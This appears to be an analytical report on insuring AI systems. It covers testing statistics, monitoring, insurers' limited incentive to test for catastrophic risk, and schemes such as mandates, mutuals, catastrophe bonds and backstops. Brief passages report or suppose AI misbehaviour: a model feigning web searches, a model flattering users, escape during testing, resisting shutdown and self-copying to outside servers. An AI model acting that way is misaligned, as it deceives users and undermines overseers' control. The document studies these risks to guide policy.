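Once developers have fixed the failures that tests reveal, the remaining risk is mostly from failures nobody has seen. A method from 1953 estimates this risk from the number of kinds of failure that appeared only once. If ten kinds of failure each appeared once in 5,000 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 10 in 5,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that a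 developer can check the estimate after every run and stop when it is low enough. Ordinary confidence bounds become too optimistic if the developer stops testing as soon as the result looks good.

### Whether scores predict failures or claims

The best evidence that tests can predict real failure rates comes from the OpenAI study. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed misbehaviour. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

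These results are encouraging but too rough to set a precise premium. A fivefold error in either direction would put the $1.4 million estimate anywhere from $280,000 to $7 million. The worst prediction was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall as the study's method.

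For a misbehaviour to lead to a claim, someone also has to suffer a loss, notice it and seek payment, and the policy has to cover it. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI test scores with later insurance claims, possibly because no claim histories exist.

Xu and colleagues come closest to a pricing test. They score records of an agent's actions, giving the most weight to irreversible ones, and combine the score with the value of the customer's assets. On simulated policies, their method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But they also used their own rules to generate the simulated losses, so the small error mainly shows that the method is consistent. On 5,000 records from real coding agents, the score ranked runs by danger only moderately well (0.637, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

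Trout and colleagues cite the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers, which paid out an average of 29% of premiums over several years, far below the market as a whole. They credit stricter selection and required safeguards. But ranking insurers by the share they paid out guarantees some gap, and high prices or luck can also lower that share. AI insurance needs a study more like Marsh McLennan's, which compared security questionnaires with later claims.

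Such a study would need several years of claims. Suppose insurers cover 1,000 agents, 2% of which produce a claim each year, and the worse-scoring half has twice as many claims as the other half. The 20 claims would split about 13 to 7, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in about one year out of four. Both the agents and the tests would change while the insurers collected enough claims.

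Performance warranties avoid much of this problem because the score itself triggers payment. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re offer up to €15 million of this cover. Slides from a Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) seminar recommend checking how performance varies over time and across subsets of the data.

Suppose a lender's software misreads 1% of 10,000 sample applications, and the software's seller guarantees an error rate of no more than 2%. The sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to have distorted the test result much. The premium mainly covers the risk that next year's applications will differ from the sample and push the error rate above 2%.

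### What fire insurers score instead

Fire insurers have long used scores to set prices. The Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the standard AI exclusions, rates American communities from 0 to 105.5 points on their fire departments, water supply and emergency communications. Its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule is based on one that the National Board of Fire Underwriters introduced in 1915. A separate schedule grades how well a community adopts and enforces building codes, using more than 1,200 pieces of data. Property insurers charge less where the scores are better.

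Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring, stress tests and management. It would help most with rare disasters because, like a fire schedule, it would grade protections without waiting for losses. A town with good hydrants will probably lose fewer buildings in a large fire, even if it hasn't had one for decades. Similarly, an agent that cannot export the customer database is a better risk than one that merely hasn't done so in 5,000 trials.

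The difficulty is deciding how many points each safeguard deserves. Fire insurers could compare losses in towns with good and bad water supplies, but the weights in an AI schedule would at first be guesses. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. This supports the codes but doesn't show that any particular number of points is right. Fire schedules also grade things that change slowly, such as water mains, which a town can't install just for an inspection.

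### Retesting and live monitoring

AIUC-1 requires quarterly retests, which shorten the time an insurer relies on an old result from a year to three months. Retesting does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. Four tests of 5,000 trials each, all without a failure, would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.015% only if the agent stayed the same all year and the testers used new prompts each time.

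Live monitoring provides far more data than testing. An agent with 10 million requests a year handles about 27,000 a day from real users, over five times as many as in the 5,000-trial test. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could tell insurers which model version a customer uses, whether its content filters are on and how often its agent moves money or runs code. Mondaq adds records of when employees overrode the system and who approved changes to it.

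Several proposals would tie premiums directly to such data. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Fintech & Financial services* suggests premiums that rise with each use and fall for well-monitored systems. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) goes further, pricing each consequential action, such as a refund, before the agent carries it out and charging it against a limited reserve. Munich Re says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it can already price a model's performance risk automatically in real time, but this is the seller's own claim.

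More data helps only if someone can spot the failures in it, and a customer who believes a wrong answer may never complain. Li and colleagues show how an evaluator can use a cheap automated judge, have people check only some of its decisions, and still keep the statistical guarantee. The $5 million disaster would still be too rare to measure, but monitoring could reveal near misses, such as blocked attempts to open restricted records.

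Monitoring also requires a person or program to read customers' conversations. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data. They left out corporate accounts and companies that reach the models through their own software, which are the uses business insurance would mostly cover. Predictions from a public collection of older conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside tester could therefore learn something about a chatbot without private records, but the researchers did not check whether this works for agents that act inside a company's systems.

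Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward deeper access with much lower premiums. Customers may still refuse to give that access, as most drivers did when their car insurer offered a discount for a monitoring device. Logs can also be used against the company that keeps them. A Mondaq article describes likely disputes over missing records, ignored alerts and problems visible in the data before a loss, any of which could give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. A company that fears this has a reason to record less. Model providers could send insurers summaries instead of the conversations, but they would then be supplying the evidence on losses their own models may have caused.

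## Why insurers lose their reason to test for catastrophic AI risks

An insurer gains from a safety test only if the test reduces the claims the insurer pays, which are capped at the policy limit. Suppose a frontier AI model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, for example by helping attackers shut down a country's power and payment systems. If a test showed the developer how to halve that chance, society's expected loss would fall from $100 million a year to $50 million.

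If an insurer covers the developer up to $50 million, the test cuts the insurer's expected claims from this disaster from $50,000 a year to $25,000. If the test costs $5 million a year, society gets back ten times what it spends, but the insurer would get back only half a cent on the dollar, so it won't fund the test.

| Policy limit | Insurer's yearly saving from the fix |
|---|---|
| Loss excluded | $0 |
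| $50 million | $25,000 |
| $500 million | $250,000 |
| $2 billion | $1 million |
| $20 billion | $10 million |
| No limit | $50 million |

The policy limit matters even more for precautions that make a disaster smaller. Suppose a faster way to shut the model down would cut the loss from $100 billion to $1 billion without making the disaster any less likely. Society would save an average of $99 million a year. An insurer with a limit of $500 million would save nothing, because it would still pay the full $500 million for the smaller disaster.

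The first row of the table often applies. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would rule out coverage for the attack on power and payments. An exclusion can still push policyholders to reduce the risk. In the 1990s insurers excluded losses from the Y2K bug, which threatened to make old software misread the year 2000, and pressed their customers to repair their systems. But insurers and customers knew what that fault was and when it would take effect.

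### Where private cover runs out

Published figures for the most that insurers can cover differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it marks |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Munich Re's highest limit for AI errors |
| About $500 million | Catastrophe cover for one AI developer, above which Trout expects too few insurers to sell |
| Low billions | The largest single property and liability policies, such as those for airlines |
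| About $20 billion | The most that Trout thinks one company can buy across all its policies |
| $32.5 billion | Insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001, spread over many policyholders (2001 dollars) |
| About $1.1 trillion | The combined surplus of American property and liability insurers |

The $100 billion disaster is five times Trout's $20 billion ceiling for one company, a rough upper bound he inferred from the largest policies he could find. American insurers together could pay for it with about 9% of their surplus, but that surplus also has to cover claims on every house, car and factory they insure.

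Even in cyber insurance, a much older market than AI insurance, insurers would probably bear only a small part of a very large loss. Trout cites two American estimates from 2023, one of $30 billion in insured losses in a 1-in-250 year and the other of $1.1 trillion in economic costs over five years from a major attack. The estimates describe different events, so their ratio only hints at the share insurers would bear.

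Anthropic made a similar point about AI in October 2026, in the registration statement for its initial public offering. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An expert told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public routinely disclose long lists of risks, so the warning is weaker evidence than an insurer's refusal would be.

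Insurers told Trout that a developer might be able to buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber cover. At 6%, a $300 million policy costs $18 million a year. If the true chance of disaster is 0.1% a year, expected claims are $300,000, and nearly all of the premium is a charge for not knowing the risk.

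This gives testing a value that the first table leaves out. If insurers halved the price because of a test, the developer would save $9 million a year, so it might pay for the test. But even thousands of clean trials can't show whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% or 1%.

Solvency rules can also fail to cover very rare losses. The disaster in the example is a 1-in-1,000 event, so an insurer could pass the usual 1-in-200-year solvency test and still sell enough cover for the disaster to bankrupt it. Any loss beyond what it could pay would fall on its policyholders and their victims, so the insurer would be as judgment-proof as a small factory.

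### One model behind thousands of policies

Accumulation might seem to give insurers a stronger reason to test. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 businesses whose agents all run on the same model, with a limit of $5 million each. If a fault in the model led to a full payout on every policy, the insurer would pay $5 billion. A test that halved a 0.1% annual chance of this would save the insurer $2.5 million a year on average, a hundred times what it would save on the single $50 million policy.

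The insurer's contracts are with the 1,000 businesses, so it has no right to examine the model. Even if it could, rival insurers with customers on the same model would benefit without paying for the tests. The insurer can also remove the $5 billion exposure without testing, by adding a paragraph to its policies that excludes failures that begin with the model provider. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently manage AI accumulation risk through exclusions of this kind and through coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

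They describe several ways in which one cause could reach many policies:

- **A provider's update.** In 2025 OpenAI made one of its ChatGPT models more agreeable, then withdrew the change about a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing some people's delusions.
- **A popular application.** Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.
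- **The cloud.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on.
- **A court ruling.** One appeal decision could widen liability for every developer or every business that uses agents.

A new model can also raise the risk without any fault. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. A model like that changes the odds of a cyberattack even for policyholders who have never used it.

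Losses can also accumulate at the developer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, however large. If one fault triggered many of these promises, Anthropic would owe money on all of them.

So far no shared fault has produced a major loss. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, and that developers fix flaws quickly. They worry more about millions of agents from different companies interacting, as trading programs do in a stock-market crash. They estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

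### Attackers, untraceable harm and late claims

Testing prevents less harm from attackers than from faults. Once a bug is fixed, it stays fixed, but an attacker who finds one model well guarded can switch to another. The first developer's insurer then avoids a claim, even though the attack still happens.

Insurance can even encourage a crime by making the victim better able to pay. Trout cites anecdotal evidence that bans on kidnap insurance reduced kidnappings. But he also cites research crediting the few insurers that dominate this market with keeping kidnapping under control, so insurers can sometimes limit crime.

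A liability insurer also pays nothing if no court can connect the harm to its customer. Trout thinks developers would often escape liability for harm caused by many agents interacting, because victims could not show whose agent caused it. If there were only a 10% chance that a court would hold the developer liable for the $100 billion disaster, the insurer's saving would fall from $25,000 a year to $2,500.

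A long delay between harm and claims further reduces an insurer's reason to test. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. By then some of the companies no longer existed, and higher premiums could not change what the others had done. At an interest rate of 5%, a $50 million claim paid in 30 years has a present value of about $11.6 million. With a 10% chance of liability and a 30-year delay, the fix is worth about $580 a year to the insurer. A claims-made policy, which covers only claims made while it is in force, could reduce that value to zero.

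Trout and colleagues think long delays are less likely with AI than with toxic materials, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months and faults don't stay hidden for long. This is a good argument about software bugs, but it barely applies to slow effects on people, such as those who rely on a chatbot for years.

### Developers' ability to pay

A developer that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it, which keeps coverage limits low. Trout estimated in 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion liability, but that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. He thought the survival of Anthropic and OpenAI would depend on whether their investors put in more money.

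His answer for Anthropic is now out of date. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as showing $131 billion on hand. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but thezvi attributes the loss to the accounting treatment of notes whose value rose with the company's, and puts cash flow at positive $3.9 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay a $20 billion judgment. A $100 billion judgment would take about three-quarters of its cash, and it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It almost certainly could not pay a $1 trillion judgment.

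A developer that would have to pay the full $100 billion saves $50 million a year from the fix, 2,000 times as much as an insurer with a $50 million limit. If the developer still doesn't run the test, the reason is probably not a lack of assets. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. An outside insurer might counter both, but only with a lot of its own money at stake.

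Some AI researchers fear that advanced systems could cause human extinction, and Anthropic mentions "existential risks to humanity" in its filing. Insurers' expected claims from extinction are zero, however likely it is, because no claimant, court or insurer would be left.

Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but argues that work to prevent insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones, to the extent that they share causes. A test that stops a model from copying itself to outside servers could plausibly help prevent both, but a safeguard against leaked customer data would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

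### Dangers insurers priced and dangers they missed

Trout looked at how insurers had handled earlier catastrophes and concluded that they do fairly well with dangers they recognise, even with little data, and very badly with dangers they haven't thought of.

Insurers failed most clearly with terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2001 attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. The premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

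After the withdrawal, many borrowers could no longer buy the insurance their bank loans required. Trout and colleagues write that this stopped large construction projects and grounded commercial flights until the federal government stepped in. They fear the same could happen after an AI disaster, because most AI cover is also silent and unpriced.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced both results. Life insurers had long used records of past epidemics in their models, and did fairly well. Business interruption insurers, who pay for income lost when a company has to close, had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against some of them. Trout also blames the pandemic for cyber insurers' losses in 2020 and 2021, because people working from home were easier to attack, but this can only be part of the explanation, since ransomware groups had begun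 changing their methods in late 2019.

Nuclear insurance is his best example of success. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were charging as if a serious accident would happen once in 400 reactor-years. The government's main report at the time estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' implied rate was closer to the truth. But premiums also include an extra charge for uncertainty, so insurers may not have believed the 1-in-400 figure.

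Profits are weak evidence that an insurer charges enough to cover a rare catastrophe. An insurer that covers an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has a 94% chance of never paying for it in 60 years, so almost any premium would look adequate. The nuclear pool's success also applies only to the part of the damage it covers, and Trout notes that its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has not grown substantially since 1957.

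Developers, researchers and now a share prospectus have described the danger of AI catastrophes, whereas nobody in the insurance industry seems to have described an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 before it happened. Insurers might therefore price cover for the first few hundred million dollars of losses reasonably well, but that would not give them a reason to prevent the rest of a $100 billion loss.

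### Insurers with more at stake

There is evidence that insurers work harder on prevention when a single loss could hurt them badly. They usually enter a new market by selling small policies and learning the risk from claims. That is too dangerous when one claim could cost billions, so they have to study the risk beforehand or stay out. Regulators also take more control of an insurer as its capital runs down, so its managers have a reason to stay well clear of failure. For an insurer with a very large policy limit, a test is therefore worth more than its expected savings.

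Trout finds the same pattern in pollution insurance. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes makes firms more careless, while cover for large spills and leaks seems to reduce harm. Some of the evidence on leaks comes from the fuel-tank research, in which owners in both states had cover.

None of these losses came near $100 billion. At a $2 billion limit, which few companies in any industry can buy, the fix saves the insurer $1 million a year. That could pay for a small team of engineers, but not a $5 million test. The evidence gives good reason to think higher limits would lead to more testing, but much less reason to think there would be enough of it.

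### Catastrophes insurers could help measure

Insurers can contribute most where a disaster has smaller versions that they can count, and where its victims would know whom to sue.

| Possible catastrophe | What tests or records could show | Who could claim |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in a shared model disrupts thousands of businesses | Outages, bad updates and attacks that hit fewer agents | The businesses, on their own policies |
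| A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Escapes in controlled tests, and break-ins like those of July 2026 | The victims, if the logs survive |
| Attackers make a biological weapon with a model's help | How much the model helps, but not who will try | Victims, if they can prove the model's part |
| Many companies' agents set off a financial crash | Very little so far | Unclear |
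| Humans permanently lose control of an AI system | Warning signs, such as a model resisting shutdown | Possibly nobody |

*Understanding AI risk*, a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling, makes a similar distinction, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses. Failures across many organisations, losses with no clear culprit and extreme scenarios with little history are far harder to manage. He also cautions against using counts of reported AI incidents to estimate losses. Those counts grew by about 30% to 62% a year, depending on the database, but some of that growth came from wider use of AI and more reporting.

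Insurers already have suitable methods for the first two rows. They use physical models to estimate hurricane damage and maps of computer networks to estimate how far a cyberattack could spread. For AI, they could similarly count how many policyholders depend on each model and estimate what a week without it would cost them. An insurer could then estimate its possible losses, even if nobody knew how likely they were.

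Estimating the chance of a deliberate attack is much harder, but insurers have had to try. The federal government requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter 2026) argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Underwriters have told researchers that their terrorism models are very uncertain but better than nothing. An AI version could give a rough figure for the risk of an attack with a biological weapon. Testing how much an AI model would help the attackers requires specialist laboratories and sometimes classified information, and an insurer that excludes such attacks has no financial reason to pay for the tests.

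## Proposals to extend insurer-paid testing to catastrophic AI risks

An insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion would save about $1 million a year from a fix that halved a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, so it would not pay $5 million a year for the testing that led to the fix. Several writers have proposed ways to give someone a larger financial stake in preventing such a disaster. Most would legally require developers to buy insurance, because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay.

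### Two ways to write an insurance mandate

Trout compares two possible laws. The first would require many AI developers, and businesses that use their models, to carry liability insurance for a wide range of harms, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers could add exclusions, and a company could satisfy the law through a captive, an insurer that it owns. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business, put only some effort into pricing it, and learn the rest from claims. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would insure through captives, so no outsider would examine the companies with the most dangerous models.

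The law he prefers would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to catastrophes that the law names. It would require:

- a limit of about $2 billion or more
- no exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for failures that spread across many companies' agents
- an insurer with a strong financial rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best
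- no captive that belongs to a single developer

The law could also make the insurer search regularly for dangers that nobody has priced yet.

Trout expects few insurers to offer more than about $500 million of this cover voluntarily. If the law required $2 billion of cover and nobody sold it, frontier development would have to stop, which he calls "a pyrrhic victory". He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. This is a pool that insurance regulators can authorise, and can force insurers to join, when the ordinary market won't cover a risk. He expects it to charge more than a mutual and to spend less on prevention.

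Either body would probably be the only seller. Suppose five developers each have $2 billion of cover and the same 0.1% risk. If one insurer covered all five, research that halved the risk at every developer would save it $5 million a year, so it would break even if the research cost that much. If each developer had a different insurer, each insurer would save only $1 million a year and would prefer to copy the others' results.

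The price of the cover could matter more than the claims. The lowest rate that insurers quoted Trout, for much smaller policies, was 6% of the limit. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million a year. If a test led the insurer to charge 5% instead, the developer would save $20 million a year, four times the cost of the test, though the discount would depend heavily on the underwriter's judgement.

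### Weil's insurable layer and damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor who contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that insurers should do the job that some bills give to licensed private verifiers. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire an independent firm to do it, and could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem.

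The policy would cover the whole company for a year at a time. The company would need a fresh assessment if it began a new frontier training run, decided to release a model's weights so that anyone could run it, or if its models showed capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

Weil accepts that in an extreme disaster insurers would be judgment-proof too, and "would have no more at stake than a paid auditor". His mandate therefore covers only what he calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for. For the rest, he would keep some public oversight, require insurers to publish their risk assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones.

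He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, on top of compensation for the victim. Suppose weak containment gives a developer a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of a small escape that ends in a lawsuit. The catastrophe's expected cost is $1 billion a year, but no court could collect $1 trillion. If the court added $10 billion in punitive damages after a small escape, the developer would face the same expected cost, and it might be able to pay the $10 billion.

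This is an ingenious way around the judgment-proof problem, but it would be hard for courts to apply. A court would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, and a tenfold error would turn $10 billion into $1 billion or $100 billion. Some American states also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. In those states, the threat of such damages might make a developer more careful without giving its insurer a reason to test. Trout and colleagues report that scholars disagree on whether to expand punitive damages, as Weil wants, or limit them to make liability easier to insure.

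### A mutual of competing developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist of AIUC propose a mutual in which frontier developers would insure one another. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. AIUC could benefit from such a scheme, since it already sells tests and arranges insurance.

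Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators lend them to INPO. This would bring in expertise that insurers and governments mostly lack. Trout and colleagues expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to help run the mutual but not to supply most of its money.

With five equal members, a $2 billion loss would cost each $400 million. The member that caused it would bear 20%, compared with 5% in the example of 20 textile mills. A small mutual therefore preserves more of each member's incentive to be careful, but spreads the risk much less.

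Inspections would do little if members could leave the mutual whenever they disliked the findings. Under Trout's mandate, a developer without cover could not legally operate at the frontier, so the mutual could in effect stop a member by withdrawing its cover. Members might hesitate to use that power against each other, since it could later be used against them. They might also use it too eagerly against a new competitor.

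Sharing an insurer would also let rivals see one another's models and plans. American power companies faced less of this problem when they set up INPO, because most sold electricity in separate territories. Trout answers part of the worry about competition by arguing that if the law allowed captives, the largest developers would insure themselves and smaller ones might find no cover at all. Barring captives wouldn't protect trade secrets, so the mutual would probably need its own permanent inspectors, who could grade a member without showing its work to the others.

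A different rule could push developers towards a mutual insurer without requiring them to buy insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) summarizes a proposal for shared residual liability, under which the other frontier developers would pay whatever a bankrupt one could not. If a developer caused $100 billion of harm and could pay only $60 billion, four others might owe $10 billion each. They would have good reason to watch each other and to insure together, as many large American law firms do despite competing for clients. But a developer with no right to inspect its rivals could do little to reduce the risk of having to pay for harm they caused.

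### Selling the risk to bond investors

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead of insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that each developer set up a separate legal entity to sell them. The entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them yearly interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Because the full amount would be set aside from the start, victims would not depend on an insurer's solvency.

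The bonds' coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge tied to the developer's score in a safety index. Independent evaluators would provide the assessments used in the index, and developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits. The proposal doesn't specify who would pay the evaluators. The developer is the most likely payer, since it could not sell its bonds without their assessments.

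The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Five developers paying $10 million each could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million in total. Regulation and wider participation might later raise this to between $3 billion and $5 billion. The 2% is a guess, and presumably includes losses from many events smaller than a $100 billion disaster.

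The index gives developers a modest incentive. If a better score lowered a developer's coupon from 14% to 10%, the developer would save $4 million a year on $100 million of bonds. That would almost cover the $5 million test, though the index might well lower the coupon by less.

The bond also has to define a catastrophe. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is quick, but the payout may not match the harm. Paying when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold avoids arguments over whose model was at fault but makes careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. Under the proposal, a bond could combine these methods, for example by setting money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

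Investors might not want these bonds, since a major AI disaster would probably also bring down their technology shares. According to the proposal, a failure to sell at plausible prices would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators assumed. It could equally mean that investors had no way to judge the danger. Trout and colleagues are more sceptical, because somebody would still have to do the expensive assessment before the sale. They note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

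### A government backstop, free or priced

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three layers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. He bases this partly on the American law on nuclear accidents and the federal terrorism insurance programme. Trout and colleagues would also have the government provide the top layer, but they would use the developers' mutual for catastrophes, so developers would bear more of the losses before taxpayers did.

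Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism insurance programme, under which the government shares insurers' losses after an attack, a straight subsidy, and cite evidence that it has reduced precautions. The other American precedent, the nuclear scheme, makes the industry pay for losses first and has earned the government modest net revenue.

Suppose a backstop covers losses between $2 billion and $100 billion, and the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is again 0.1%. The government's expected cost is $98 million a year. If the backstop is free, a developer that halves the chance of disaster saves the government $49 million a year but gains nothing from this layer. The developer also gains nothing under a flat fee of $98 million, because the fee doesn't change after the fix. If the fee is adjusted to match the expected cost, the developer saves $49 million a year and has ample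 reason to pay for a $5 million test.

The government would then have to judge the test results, the same task that makes insurers reluctant to sell the cover. Trout thinks prediction markets might help the government set fees, but says they need considerable work first. Instead of charging for a backstop, the government could attach conditions to it, such as the security requirements and transparency rules that Trout and colleagues mention. These would amount to ordinary regulation in return for a promise to pay.

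Critics of backstops worry that developers will take less care if the state pays. Trout and colleagues reply that the state would already have to rescue victims, and perhaps companies, after a disaster, and that nobody now pays it to do so. This is a good argument for charging a fee for a backstop, but not for providing one free, which would only make the state's existing promise of rescue more certain.

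The think tank CSIS proposes four interventions, including changes to incident reporting, auditing and government support, for businesses that cannot get ordinary insurance for using AI. Better incident records would help insurers price everyday losses, but would help much less with disasters that have no smaller versions to record.

The table applies the same invented risk to each scheme. Its last column gives the yearly value of the fix that halves a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss.

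| Scheme | Who must buy | Who tests | Who pays above the limit | Value of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mandate, $100 million limit | Many developers and users of AI | Insurers, lightly | The developer, then its victims | Nothing if insurers exclude catastrophes, otherwise $50,000 to the insurer |
| Narrow mandate, $2 billion limit | Frontier developers | A specialist insurer | The developer, then its victims | $1 million to the insurer for each developer |
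| Weil's mandate | Frontier developers | Insurers or firms they hire | The developer, then its victims | Depends on the limit |
| Mutual of five developers, $2 billion each | All five, if the law requires cover | The mutual's inspectors | The developer, or the other members if they share liability | $5 million to the mutual, if the fix works at all five |
| Catastrophe bonds, $100 million for each developer | Nobody, unless a regulator requires it | Independent evaluators | The developer, then its victims | Up to about $4 million to the developer |
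| Free backstop above $2 billion | Developers buy the first $2 billion | The insurer of the first $2 billion | The government, up to $100 billion | Nothing beyond the $1 million to the insurer |
| Backstop with an accurate risk-based fee | The same | The insurer, and the government or its evaluators | The government, up to $100 billion | $49 million to the developer, besides the insurer's $1 million |

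One developer's test is worth far more than it costs only under the last scheme, and that result assumes that the government can measure the risk.

### Audits without an insurer

Several new laws and bills call for testing without involving insurers. In all of them the developer is the likely payer.

California's SB 813 uses private certifiers. As Weil described it in July 2026, the bill would shield developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Weil wrote that the bill had failed for the session, but the governor reportedly signed it in September together with AB 1405. An early version of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Whoever hires the auditor would pay.

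Connecticut's law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a pilot in which the consumer-protection department can approve up to five private verifiers. A certificate would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers, who would normally pay for a legally required audit.

The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, registered evaluators would periodically review each developer and its models and report any imminent grave risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule removes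 the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator might still worry about losing next year's contract.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes an external auditor for each company. The companies would pay for the auditors, and no court could enforce the promise. The only link to insurance that has drawn attention so far is David Sacks's suggestion that insurers might deny directors' cover over a reported safety problem.

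Weil objects that a verifier who depends on the developer for work will be lenient, and that a licensing agency could catch this only if it had the expertise the government wanted to outsource. His argument is most persuasive for ordinary losses, where an insurer would lose money on a bad assessment. He concedes that in extreme disasters the insurer has no more at stake than the auditor, so replacing one with the other would gain little. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests a simpler remedy. The government could assign the evaluator, pay it a fixed fee from a charge on developers, and have someone else repeat part of the work.

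A certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits also reduces the role of insurance, because the developer has less liability to insure and the insurer has fewer claims to prevent.

### No basis for a price

The most serious objection is that insurers cannot tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a senior fellow, argues that insurers are unlikely to model AI risks accurately or to make their customers reduce them. As evidence, it cites its finding that cyber insurers' efforts did little to reduce customers' overall risk.

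Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell coverage, and can set that price high when it has little evidence. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of losses on which to base prices. A developer whose systems are hard to evaluate would pay more, which he likens to a tax on opacity. This would encourage developers to disclose more to insurers, but charging all of them a high price would not give any of them a reason to be safer than its rivals.

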